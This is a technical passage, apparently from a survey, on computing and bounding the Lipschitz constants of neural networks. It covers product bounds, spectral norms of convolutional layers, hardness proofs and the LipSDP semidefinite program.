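is a Lipschitz bound and never exceeds the product bound. They present it as new, but Combettes and Pesquet had already proved that it bounds the constant. In ℓ2 it can be worse than the product, because taking absolute values may increase the spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the norm rises from √2 to 2.

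Their stronger bound combines both ideas by taking absolute values of the grouped matrices in each term of the average, then computing one norm of their product instead of multiplying separate norms. For two layers, the bound is ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖ |W₂| |W₁| ‖). It is never larger than the Combettes–Pesquet bound in the same norm, and it was exact on one test network whose constant Pintore and Després knew in closed form. However, its terms do not split into separate norms, so the recursion does not apply directly.

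### The norm of the multiplied matrices is not a lower bound

Removing every ReLU from a network leaves a linear map with Lipschitz constant ‖Wₘ…W₁‖. Some papers treat this number as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the original network. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) does so, citing Combettes and Pesquet.

The split identity is a counterexample to the claim that ‖Wₘ…W₁‖ is a lower bound on a network's true Lipschitz constant. Its matrices multiply to 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, but its true constant is 1. Combettes and Pesquet prove only that ‖Wₘ…W₁‖ is at most the gate maximum, and hence at most their bound. The confusion probably arises because they call any valid upper bound "a Lipschitz constant" of the network.

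The two test networks show how the quantities compare:

| | True constant | Norm of multiplied matrices | Gate maximum | Combettes–Pesquet | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Split identity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With only one hidden layer there is no middle matrix to split, so SeqLip's exact value equals the gate maximum.

None of the upper bounds for the split identity is below 2, because they all use only the weights. Changing both hidden biases from 0 to 1 turns the network into ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has slope 2 for x between −1 and 1. A bound that ignores biases must hold for this network too, so it cannot be below 2. With the original biases, the two gates are never open together except at the kink, but the gate maximum is taken over every combination of gates, including both open.

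*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) correctly states that if a gate pattern occurs in some region of inputs, the norm of the matrix WₘDₘ₋₁…D₁W₁ for that pattern is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. The norm of the product of the weight matrices alone is therefore a lower bound if some region of inputs opens every gate, which has to be checked for each network.

Combettes and Pesquet prove that if all weights are nonnegative, the norm of the product of the weight matrices is an upper bound instead. This is because closing a gate can then only reduce the entries of the Jacobian. When inputs are unrestricted, the bound is exact, because a large enough positive input opens every gate on a path with nonzero weights.

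### Skip connections, pooling and other layers

Many modern networks are not simple chains. A residual block adds its input x to the output of a few layers φ, so it returns x + φ(x). If φ has Lipschitz bound K, the block has bound 1 + K, because the change in a sum is at most the sum of the changes.

AutoLip, also from Scaman and Virmaux, extends this to any network that software can differentiate automatically. It goes through the operations in the order the network computes them. For each operation, it multiplies the bound on each input by the largest possible derivative with respect to that input, and adds the results. On a chain of layers, AutoLip reduces to the product bound.

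Written out in full, this calculation is a sum with one product for every path from the network's input to its output. AutoLip's recursion already computes this sum, though Luo and colleagues, who derive the path formula, say they know of no earlier explicit bound for general networks with skip connections. For two residual blocks with branch bounds a and b, multiplying the block bounds gives (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, which is the sum over the four paths. Luo and colleagues describe multiplying the bounds of successive blocks as tighter than summing over paths, but it is tighter only if a better method bounds the individual blocks.

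Residual blocks, which compute x + φ(x), add another source of looseness because φ(x) may partly cancel x. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, but its Lipschitz bound is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Ten such blocks shrink the input by a factor of 1,024, but the product of their bounds is about 58.

Average pooling replaces each window of values with its mean, so it has a norm like any other linear layer. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 in ℓ∞, and also in ℓ2 if the windows do not overlap. Szegedy and colleagues use a factor of 1 for AlexNet, but AlexNet's windows do overlap, because they are three values wide and move two at a time. A single value can therefore be the maximum of four windows, and increasing it by 1 changes the output by √4 = 2 in ℓ2. Each of the three pooling layers needs a factor of 2, which raises the figure of 790,000 to about 6.3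 million.

In a trained network, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a fixed number. The product has to include these multipliers, but *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* points out that several earlier implementations omitted them.

Smooth activations can also add a factor to the product. GELU, a common alternative to ReLU, has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13 according to Luo and colleagues, so ten GELU layers multiply the bound by about 3.4. Its slope falls slightly below 0 for some inputs, so the equal-weight average above does not apply to GELU without changes.

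## Bounding the largest singular value of a convolutional layer

The product bound needs the spectral norm of every layer, and in many image classifiers most layers are convolutions. A convolutional layer computes each output value as a weighted sum of the inputs in a small window, using the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. Each position holds one number per channel (a colour image has three channels). With k × k windows, c_in input channels and c_out output channels, the kernel has k² · c_in · c_out weights.

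A convolutional layer is linear, so its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its matrix. For an n × n image, this matrix has c_out · n² rows and c_in · n² columns, so its size grows as n⁴ (Delattre and Cao, 2025, *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*). With 64 channels in and out and a 56 × 56 image, the matrix has about 40 billion entries and would fill 161 gigabytes, although a 3 × 3 kernel has only 36,864 weights.

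If the image is large enough to contain a full window, the matrix's ℓ∞ norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one output channel, so it doesn't depend on the matrix's size. The ℓ2 norm is harder to compute because it depends on how the windows overlap.

### Circular padding and the Fourier transform

At the edge of the image, part of the window falls outside. Zero padding fills the missing values with zeros, while circular padding takes them from the opposite edge. For the one-dimensional kernel (1, 2, 1) on four positions, the matrices are:

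| Padding | Rows of the matrix | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | (2, 1, 0, 1), (1, 2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1), (1, 0, 1, 2) | 4 |
| Zero | (2, 1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 1, 2) | 3.618 |

With circular padding, a wave that enters the layer comes out as the same wave, multiplied by a number that depends on its frequency ω. If the input at position j is e^(iωj), the kernel (1, 2, 1) returns

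e^(iω(j−1)) + 2e^(iωj) + e^(iω(j+1)) = (2 + 2 cos ω) · e^(iωj).

Only waves that complete a whole number of cycles fit around the image. With four positions, these waves have frequencies ω = 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, and their multipliers are 4, 2, 0 and 2. Since the waves are orthogonal and span all inputs, the absolute values of the multipliers are the singular values, and the norm is the largest of them, 4.

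For one input and one output channel, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that the absolute value of the sum of the weights is always a singular value under circular padding, and is the largest one if all the weights are positive. This is the multiplier at ω = 0, which here is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

With several channels, each frequency has a c_out × c_in matrix instead of a single multiplier. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, prove that the singular values of all these small matrices together are exactly those of the full layer. Their algorithm has three steps:

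1. For each pair of input and output channels, extend the k × k kernel with zeros to n × n.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each extended kernel, which gives one c_out × c_in matrix for each of the n² frequencies.
3. Compute the singular values of every small matrix and take the largest.

The code is two lines of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library. With m input and m output channels, the number of operations grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for decomposing the full matrix. For the 56 × 56 layer above, these formulas give about 9 × 10⁸ and 8 × 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors.

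Bounding the channels together can also give a smaller bound than bounding them separately. Suppose a layer applies (1, 2, 1) to one input channel and (1, −2, 1) to another, and adds the results. Each kernel alone has norm 4 on four positions, so combining their norms gives a bound of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66. The layer's actual norm is smaller because the first kernel responds most to constant signals and the second to alternating ones. The multipliers are (4, 0) at ω = 0, (2, −2) at π/2 and 3π/2, and (0, −4) at π. The longest of these vectors has length 4, so the layer's norm is 4.

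### Zero padding

Most convolutional networks use zero padding, which cuts a wave off at the edge. The layer's matrix is then Toeplitz (constant along each diagonal), without the wrapped entries in the corners.

With zero padding, the kernel (1, 2, 1) still only rescales sine waves that equal zero just outside the image. For an image on positions 1 to 4, these waves are zero at positions 0 and 5 and have frequencies π/5, 2π/5, 3π/5 and 4π/5. The largest multiplier is 2 + 2 cos(π/5) ≈ 3.618. Kernels in general have no such simple formula.

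Yi (2020) shows in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* that, for every kernel, the zero-padded norm is at most the peak of the frequency response. This peak is the largest norm of the small matrix over all frequencies, including those that do not complete a whole number of cycles across the image. The bound becomes tighter as the image grows. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), the peak is 4, and the zero-padded norm on 32 positions is 3.991.

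The circular norm is not always an upper bound on the zero-padded norm, because the multiplier's absolute value can peak between the frequencies that the circular convolution samples. For example, the kernel (1, −2, 1) has a multiplier whose absolute value peaks at 4, at ω = π. On three positions, the circular convolution samples only the frequencies 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3, so its norm is 3, while the zero-padded norm is 3.414.

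This also happens in trained networks. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports a value of 4.39 with circular padding for one layer of ResNet18, a residual network for classifying photographs. Power iteration, which can only underestimate the largest singular value, gave 4.41 with zero padding.

Adding (k − 1)/2 zeros along each dimension of the image before wrapping it around fixes this for odd k. A window centered on an original position then covers only zeros beyond the image's edge, as with zero padding. The zero-padded matrix is therefore a submatrix of the larger circular matrix, and removing rows and columns from a matrix can't increase its norm. For (1, −2, 1) on three positions, the circular norm on four positions is 4, a valid upper bound on the zero-padded norm of 3.414.

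### Power iteration errs on the unsafe side

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose. The convolution computes the first product, and the transposed convolution, which software already uses to compute gradients, computes the second. The method therefore needs neither the full matrix nor a Fourier transform, and it works directly with zero padding and any stride.

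As with any matrix, though, stopping power iteration early gives a value that is too low. On 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000, Delattre and colleagues found that it underestimated the largest singular value by an average of 3.3% after 10 steps and 0.14% after 100.

Such errors compound across layers. If the estimate for each of 20 layers were 3.3% too low, the computed product would be about half the true one, and every certified radius would be almost twice what the true product justifies. The computed product might still exceed the network's Lipschitz constant, because the product bound is usually loose, but there would be no proof that it does.

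*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) divides each kernel by its computed norm whenever that norm exceeds 1, and claims that the resulting layer has norm at most 1. It computes the norm either by the Fourier method or by five steps of power iteration. The claim holds for the Fourier method with circular padding, but it can fail with power iteration, which can underestimate the norm. For example, if a kernel has norm 2 and power iteration gives 1.94, the layer still has norm of about 1.03 after the division.

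### Gram iteration approaches from above

Gram iteration, the method in Tobler's certifier, comes from the 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂, … in decreasing order, the result after s steps is

(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), where p = 2^(s+1).

The sum contains σ₁^p and adds only nonnegative terms, so the result is never below σ₁. As p grows, the largest term dominates. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the first three values are

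- √(2² + 1²) = 2.236;
- (2⁴ + 1⁴)^(1/4) = 2.031;
- (2⁸ + 1⁸)^(1/8) = 2.001.

Convergence is slower when several singular values tie for the largest. If a matrix has 64 equal singular values, the estimate is still 3.3% too high after six steps, and each further step roughly halves the error. This slowdown affects layers whose training pushes all singular values towards 1, as in orthogonal convolutions.

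For a circular convolution, the method takes the Fourier transform as before, but runs Gram iteration on the small matrix at each frequency instead of computing its singular values. Repeated squaring would soon overflow, so the method rescales each matrix at every step and stores the logarithm of the scaling factor. It undoes the scaling at the end so that the result is still a bound.

The amount of computation grows with image size and number of channels in the same way as in Sedghi's method. Gram iteration is faster because it replaces singular value decompositions with matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very efficiently. On the random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, ten Gram steps took 1.8 milliseconds and overestimated the norm by 0.0007%, while a full decomposition took 1.47 seconds.

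For large images, evaluating even the n² frequencies takes a lot of computation. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, sample a coarser grid of frequencies and multiply the result by 1/(1 − α)^(1/p) to allow for a peak between samples. For odd k, they set α = p(k − 1)/(2n₀), where n₀ is the number of samples per side.

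This α is half of what the cited theorem requires, and the resulting number can be too low. For example, the outer product of (1, −2, 1) with itself is a 3 × 3 kernel whose norm on a 4 × 4 circular image is 16. A 3 × 3 grid of samples gives 9, and with s = 0 the factor is √3, so the supposed bound is only 15.6. Doubling α restores the guarantee but requires more than p(k − 1) samples per side. The correction is still small on fine grids, adding about 1.3% for a 3 × 3 kernel with 224 samples per side and five Gram steps.

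### Bounds from the kernel alone

Other methods avoid the dependence on image size by bounding the peak of the frequency response directly from the kernel. For (1, 2, 1), the multiplier at frequency ω is the dot product of the kernel with the vector (e^(−iω), 1, e^(iω)). The kernel has Euclidean length √6 ≈ 2.449 and the vector has Euclidean length √3, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the multiplier is at most √3 · √6 ≈ 4.243.

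The factor √3 is necessary, since 2.449 alone is not an upper bound on the norm under either padding. It is a lower bound, because (1, 2, 1) appears as part of a row of the matrix.

Practitioners often use the norm of the reshaped kernel on its own. A common version of spectral normalization, a training method that divides each layer by its norm, arranges the kernel as a matrix with c_out rows and k² · c_in columns and uses that matrix's spectral norm. Sedghi and colleagues object that this norm is often quite different from the layer's norm. For a one-channel 3 × 3 kernel with every weight equal to 1, the reshaped norm is 3, while the layer's norm under circular padding is 9. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) still uses the kernel's norm to approximate the layer's norm.

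Singla and Feizi's bound from 2021, known as Fantastic Four, uses four ways of reshaping the kernel into a matrix. The rows can stand for

- output channels;
- input channels;
- output channels combined with vertical positions in the window;
- output channels combined with horizontal positions.

In each case the columns cover the remaining dimensions. The bound is k times the smallest of the four spectral norms. It was derived for circular padding, but Yi proved that it also holds for zero padding.

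Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, improve on this by keeping the kernel as a four-dimensional array. Because a two-dimensional wave is the product of a vertical wave and a horizontal one, they multiply the kernel by four unit vectors, one each for the output channels, input channels, height and width, and look for the largest result. Multiplying this maximum by k gives an upper bound on the layer's norm that is never larger than Singla and Feizi's. The new bound is at most k times the true norm, or 3 times for a 3 × 3 kernel.

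The program searches for the maximum with a form of power iteration, updating one vector at a time. If the search stops at a local maximum or stops too early, the computed value may be below the true norm. Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts, which make an underestimate less likely but do not rule it out. The vectors must also be complex, because they found a kernel for which the maximum over real vectors gives too small a bound.

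Delattre and colleagues showed in 2024 that Gram iteration can also work on the kernel directly. Away from the edges, multiplying the layer's matrix by its transpose corresponds to convolving the kernel with a reversed copy of itself. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), one step gives (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). The absolute weights add up to 16, and the square root, 4, is an upper bound on the layer's largest singular value.

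Their theorem states that this bound converges to the zero-padded norm, but for (1, 2, 1) every further step also gives 4, while the zero-padded norm on four positions is 3.618. The computation does not use the image size, so the result has to hold for arbitrarily large images, whose norms approach the peak. The kernel also grows quickly, from 3 × 3 to 129 × 129 after six steps.

### Stride

A layer with stride 2 computes only every second output along each side, so its matrix contains only some of the rows of the stride-1 matrix. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* notes that its norm therefore can't exceed that of the stride-1 matrix, so any stride-1 bound also holds for stride 2.

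The norm of a convolution at stride 1 may be a loose bound on its norm at a larger stride. For example, the filter (1, 2, 1) with circular padding on four positions has norm 4 at stride 1. Stride 2 keeps only the rows (2, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 1) of the convolution's matrix, which reduces the norm to √8 ≈ 2.828.

Regrouping the input so that its even and odd positions form two separate channels recovers this exactly. Each output is then twice one even value plus the two neighbouring odd values, and the window moves one step at a time in both channels. At frequency ω the multipliers are 2 and 1 + e^(iω), and the vector they form has length at most √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.828. Grishina and colleagues use the same regrouping in two dimensions. For a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2, it reduces the factor in front of their norm from 3 to 2, although the norm is then that of the regrouped kernel.

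### Measured accuracy and run time

Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They computed a bound for each whole network from its layer norms, then divided it by the value obtained with 100 steps of power iteration and zero padding. The Toeplitz bound in the table is a fast formula that Araujo and colleagues published in 2021. VGG16 is an older network without skip connections.

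| Method | VGG16: ratio | VGG16: time | ResNet18: ratio | ResNet18: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration (reference) | 1 | 0.64 s | 1 | 0.71 s |
| Fourier with full decompositions | 1.14 | 525 s | 1.47 | 185 s |
| Fourier with Gram iteration | 1.14 | 0.10 s | 1.47 | 0.039 s |
| Singla and Feizi | 23.9 | 0.47 s | 87.9 | 0.50 s |
| Araujo's Toeplitz bound | 4.9 billion | 0.027 s | 30 billion | 0.039 s |

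The very large ratios in the last two rows come from multiplying moderate errors across layers. For individual layers of ResNet18, Singla and Feizi's values were at most 1.8 times the circular norm, and Araujo's were 1.4 to 7.7 times the circular norm. Delattre's group says Araujo's bound is precise only for layers with a single input or output channel.

The ratio of 1.47 for the two Fourier methods is harder to explain, because padding alone does not account for it. The paper lists each layer's norm under both paddings, and the two values differ by less than 1%. Multiplied together, these differences come to only about 3%.

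One layer in the comparison has a 1 × 1 kernel, so padding makes no difference and the reshaped kernel has the same norm as the layer. That norm is 2.05, but Singla and Feizi's method returned 2.03. Their formula is a valid bound, but the code evaluated it by power iteration, which again gave an underestimate. Computing the four reshaped norms by Gram iteration would fix this.

The gap in run time matters most during training, when the weights change at every step. On CIFAR-10, training ResNet18 took 11.4 seconds per pass through the data without controlling the norms, 31.9 seconds with Gram iteration, and 6,750 seconds with full decompositions. Full decompositions were faster in Sedghi's own experiments, taking about 1.1 seconds per training step on a 32-layer network, compared with roughly 34 seconds in Delattre's test, although the networks and hardware differed.

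*Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) stores a layer's weights directly as frequency multipliers. The layer's exact norm is then the largest absolute value among the multipliers if there is a single channel, or the largest norm among the small matrices if there are several, as in Sedghi's method.

A more accurate estimate of each layer's norm improves certificates only modestly if training already controls the norms. In 2024, Delattre and colleagues took a small CIFAR-10 network that rescales each layer's weights to keep the Lipschitz constant at most 1. Replacing the rescaling rule with a tighter one based on three Gram steps raised certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.141 from 62.78% to 63.49%.

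## Why the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute

The exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest Jacobian norm over all gate patterns that occur in some region of inputs. A network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

A problem can have exponentially many candidate solutions and still be easy. Navigation software, for example, quickly finds the shortest of exponentially many routes between two cities. To show that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is hard, researchers encode a problem already known to be hard as a network, so that a fast method for computing the constant would also solve that problem. Most of the proofs start from an NP-hard problem. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input size. Such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms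 for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

### One hidden layer is enough

Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing the ℓ2 constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Their network has no biases, and its single output adds up the hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x).

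The gradient at any input is the sum of the vectors wₖ whose gates are open. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the wₖ.

Let σ be the vector of gates and W the matrix with rows wₖ. The squared length of the sum Σₖ σₖwₖ is σᵀHσ, where H = WWᵀ. Maximizing this expression over all σ with entries between 0 and 1 is a known NP-hard problem, usually stated as minimizing a concave quadratic function on a hypercube. The maximum lies at a corner of the hypercube, where every gate is 0 or 1. Scaman and Virmaux also require H to have full rank, so that the products wₖ·x can take any combination of values and every gate pattern occurs at some input.

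MAX-CUT is the problem of splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Li, Liu and You (2026) encode it in a ReLU network in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*. A simplified version of their network has one input per edge, one hidden neuron per vertex, and the form of f above. Each edge contributes +1 to the vector of one of its endpoints and −1 to the vector of the other. When the vectors for a subset of vertices are added, an edge's two entries cancel if both its endpoints are in the subset, and a single +1 or −1 remains if only one endpoint is. The squared length of the sum is therefore the number of edges between the subset and the other vertices.

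For a triangle, the three vectors are (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each has length √2, the sum of any two also has length √2, and all three add up to zero. The ℓ2 constant is √2, because the best split cuts two edges. The product bound is 3.

Håstad proved that approximating MAX-CUT within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard, a result that Li and colleagues use. Since the constant is the square root of the number of edges cut, approximating it within any factor below √(17/16) ≈ 1.03 is also NP-hard.

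### Approximate answers can be just as hard

For general networks, even approximating the Lipschitz constant in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ is hard. Jordan and Dimakis show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of order N^(1−c), for any c > 0, where N is the number of bits needed to encode the network. When c is small, this factor grows almost in proportion to N, so for large networks it is much looser than the factor of two that could be enough for a certificate.

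The proof encodes the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause can be satisfied, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

Later work shows that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, in every ℓp norm. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, trace this result to a 2025 paper by Froese and co-authors, which proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network g with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. Applying one more ReLU to the output gives a new network, ReLU(g(x)). If g is never positive, the new network outputs zero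 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An approximation within any factor must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether g is ever positive.

Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method that always returns a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant must return a positive number for some network that outputs zero everywhere. That network's true Lipschitz constant is zero, so the bound is too large by an infinite factor.

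The argument depends on the second hidden layer, which the extra ReLU adds. Froese and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer outputs zero everywhere. The theorems above therefore do not rule out a polynomial-time method guaranteed to estimate the Lipschitz constant of such a network to within, say, a factor of 2.

### Few inputs do not remove the difficulty

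In the proofs so far, the number of inputs can grow. If the number of inputs d is fixed and the network has one hidden layer of n neurons, enumerating all the linear pieces takes time of order nᵈ, up to a polynomial factor. This is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with d. A better algorithm would have an exponent that doesn't depend on d, so that d affects only a multiplier. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable.

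Froese and colleagues show that computing the constant exactly is W[1]-hard in d for every ℓp norm. W[1]-hardness is the standard evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, much as NP-hardness is evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d, so enumeration is essentially optimal.

The proof starts from the problem of finding one vertex of each colour in a graph with k colours, so that all the chosen vertices are joined to each other. The network has one input per colour. Each vertex gets a whole number, and no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. For every vertex, three neurons form a narrow spike of height 1, centred where the input for its colour equals its number. For every edge, three more neurons form a ridge of height 1 where the inputs for its two endpoints' colours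 add up to the sum of the endpoints' numbers.

Suppose the red vertices are numbered 1 and 2, the blue vertices are numbered 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. At the input (1, 8), both spikes and the ridge reach their full height, so the output is 3. At (1, 4), the output is 2, because no edge joins vertices whose numbers sum to 5. In general, the output reaches T = k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the required set, and otherwise never exceeds T − 1.

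Froese and colleagues turn heights into slopes by adding one more input, y, which shifts all the other inputs by T·y. Each rising spike or ridge then contributes 8T to the slope in y. If the graph contains the required set, all T spikes and ridges rise together at some input, and the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². If not, at least one is flat at any given input, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. With two colours, T is 3 and the two bounds are 72 and 64. The relative gap shrinks like 1/T² as T grows, so this proof rules out fast exact computation but not fast approximation to within a fixed factor.

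### A single input and many layers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is hard even for networks with one input, if they can be deep. The tent function 2·min(x, 1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1 needs only two neurons. A network that applies it n times has 2n neurons but splits the interval into 2ⁿ pieces, on each of which it is linear.

Li and colleagues encode MAX-2SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause requires at least one of two conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₃ is false". Each piece of the input range represents one setting of the variables, and on that piece the network's graph is a tent whose height equals the number of clauses satisfied. The tents are equally wide, so the tallest is also the steepest, and the Lipschitz constant is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the largest number of clauses that any setting satisfies. Approximating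 this constant within a factor below 22/21, or about 1.05, is NP-hard.

Froese and colleagues prove a stronger result, that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard for deep networks with one input. The input is a long number whose digits specify which variables in a logical formula to set to true. Successive layers extract the digits, later layers evaluate the formula, and a final ReLU makes the output zero everywhere if no assignment of the variables satisfies it.

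### Input-convex networks and zonotopes

The spikes in the clique proof require negative output weights, so the proof does not apply to input-convex networks, where all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. This constraint makes the output a convex function of the input. Input-convex networks are used in optimal control and optimal transport. The network in Scaman and Virmaux's proof is input-convex, so computing the exact constant in ℓ2 is NP-hard for this class too. Whether the computation becomes easier with few inputs remained open until 2026.

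Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) study the question geometrically in *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*. For a network with one hidden layer and output weights of 1, the sums λ₁w₁ + … + λₙwₙ, with each λ between 0 and 1, fill a polytope called a zonotope. Its vertices are exactly the gradients of the network's linear pieces, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of these gradients. For these networks, the gate maximum therefore equals the Lipschitz constant, whatever the biases. In the plane, a zonotope built from n vectors has at most 2n vertices, so computing the constant for a network with two inputs and 1,000 neurons takes at most 2,000 checks instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

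The choice of norm determines how the difficulty grows with d:

- **ℓ1 inputs.** The dual norm is the largest absolute entry. For each coordinate, it is enough to add up all the positive entries of the wₖ, then all the negative ones, and keep the larger absolute value. This takes polynomial time.
- **ℓ∞ inputs.** The dual norm is the sum of absolute entries, which is the largest value of c·z over all vectors c of signs ±1. For each c, the best subset contains every wₖ with c·wₖ > 0. There are 2ᵈ sign vectors, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable.
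- **ℓ2 inputs.** No finite list of directions is enough for every network. Das and colleagues prove W[1]-hardness for ℓ2 and for every other ℓp norm with rational p strictly between 1 and ∞.

The Lipschitz constant of the MAX-CUT network depends heavily on the norm. It is always 1 in the ℓ1 norm, but in the ℓ∞ norm it is the largest number of edges that a split of the graph's vertices can cut.

Three other proofs of the ℓ2 result appeared independently at about the same time, one of them from a pipeline of AI agents. Cao and co-authors, one of the three groups, also gave a deterministic approximation algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in d for any fixed accuracy ε. The algorithm's output is at least 1 − ε times the true constant, so dividing it by 1 − ε gives a valid Lipschitz bound.

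### Comparing the results

The papers count layers differently. Scaman and Virmaux, Froese and colleagues, and Das and colleagues count weight matrices, so their "two-layer" networks have one hidden layer. Li and colleagues count hidden layers. Jordan and Dimakis state no depth in their theorem, but Froese and colleagues place it at three layers, which means two hidden layers. The table uses hidden layers throughout:

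| Source | What is hard | Norm | Hidden layers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaman and Virmaux | exact value | ℓ2 | 1 | P ≠ NP |
| Jordan and Dimakis | nearly linear factor | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | 2 | exponential time hypothesis |
| Froese and colleagues | any factor | every ℓp | 2 | P ≠ NP |
| Froese and colleagues | exact value, few inputs | every ℓp | 1 | exponential time hypothesis |
| Li and colleagues | factor below 22/21, one input | any | grows with the problem | P ≠ NP |
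| Froese and colleagues | any factor, one input | any | grows with the problem | P ≠ NP |
| Das and colleagues | exact value, few inputs, convex | ℓp, 1 < p < ∞ | 1 | exponential time hypothesis |

### Where exact computation is feasible

If the number of inputs and the depth are fixed, enumerating the linear regions takes polynomial time. Froese and colleagues process the network one layer at a time and keep a list of regions on which everything computed so far is linear. Within a region, each neuron of the next layer switches along a flat boundary, and these boundaries divide the region into smaller ones. They use a linear program to find and discard any piece without interior. After the last layer, the network has one matrix for each region on the list, and the largest norm of these matrices is the Lipschitz constant.

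A ReLU network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(hd) linear regions. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this bound is about 10⁸ for two inputs and 10⁴⁰ for ten, and an MNIST classifier has 784 inputs.

A local constant is easy to compute if every neuron is stable throughout the region, because the network then has a single gate pattern and the constant is the norm of one matrix. If u neurons are unstable, at most 2ᵘ patterns are possible, and a linear program can check whether each one occurs.

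Neurons can be unstable even over a small region. The MAX-CUT network has no biases, so its gradient depends only on the direction of the input. Every ball around the origin, however small, therefore contains all the gate patterns, so the local constant is as hard to compute as the global one.

These hardness theorems concern worst cases. Their proofs use networks with spikes, ridges and folds placed to encode a particular problem, and none shows that training produces anything similar. Jordan and Dimakis point out that mixed-integer solvers usually finish much sooner than their worst-case running time, and they use one to compute exact constants for small networks. Semidefinite relaxations such as LipSDP take polynomial time, so the theorems imply that these relaxations are very loose on some networks. How loose they are on trained networks has to be measured.

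## LipSDP: bounding the constant with a semidefinite program

The product bound holds for any activation function that never increases distances. ReLU meets a stronger condition, that its slope always lies between 0 and 1. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition in a method called LipSDP, which bounds a network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem whose global optimum a solver can find in polynomial time.

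### From a slope to a quadratic inequality

Compare two inputs to the network. Between them, the value entering a neuron changes by some amount p, and the value leaving it changes by q. An activation function is slope-restricted on the interval from α to β if the ratio q/p lies in that interval for every pair of inputs. An equivalent condition without the division is

(q − αp)(βp − q) ≥ 0,

which holds exactly when q lies between αp and βp. For ReLU, α is 0 and β is 1, and the condition becomes q(p − q) ≥ 0.

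Control theorists call such a condition an incremental quadratic constraint. It is quadratic because each term is a product of two changes, and incremental because it compares two inputs.

A narrower slope interval [α, β] gives a smaller bound. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid's slope as between 0 and 1, which is valid, but the slope never exceeds ¼. When α is 0, the LipSDP bound includes a factor of β for each hidden layer, so using ¼ instead of 1 divides the bound for a network with five hidden layers by 4⁵ = 1,024.

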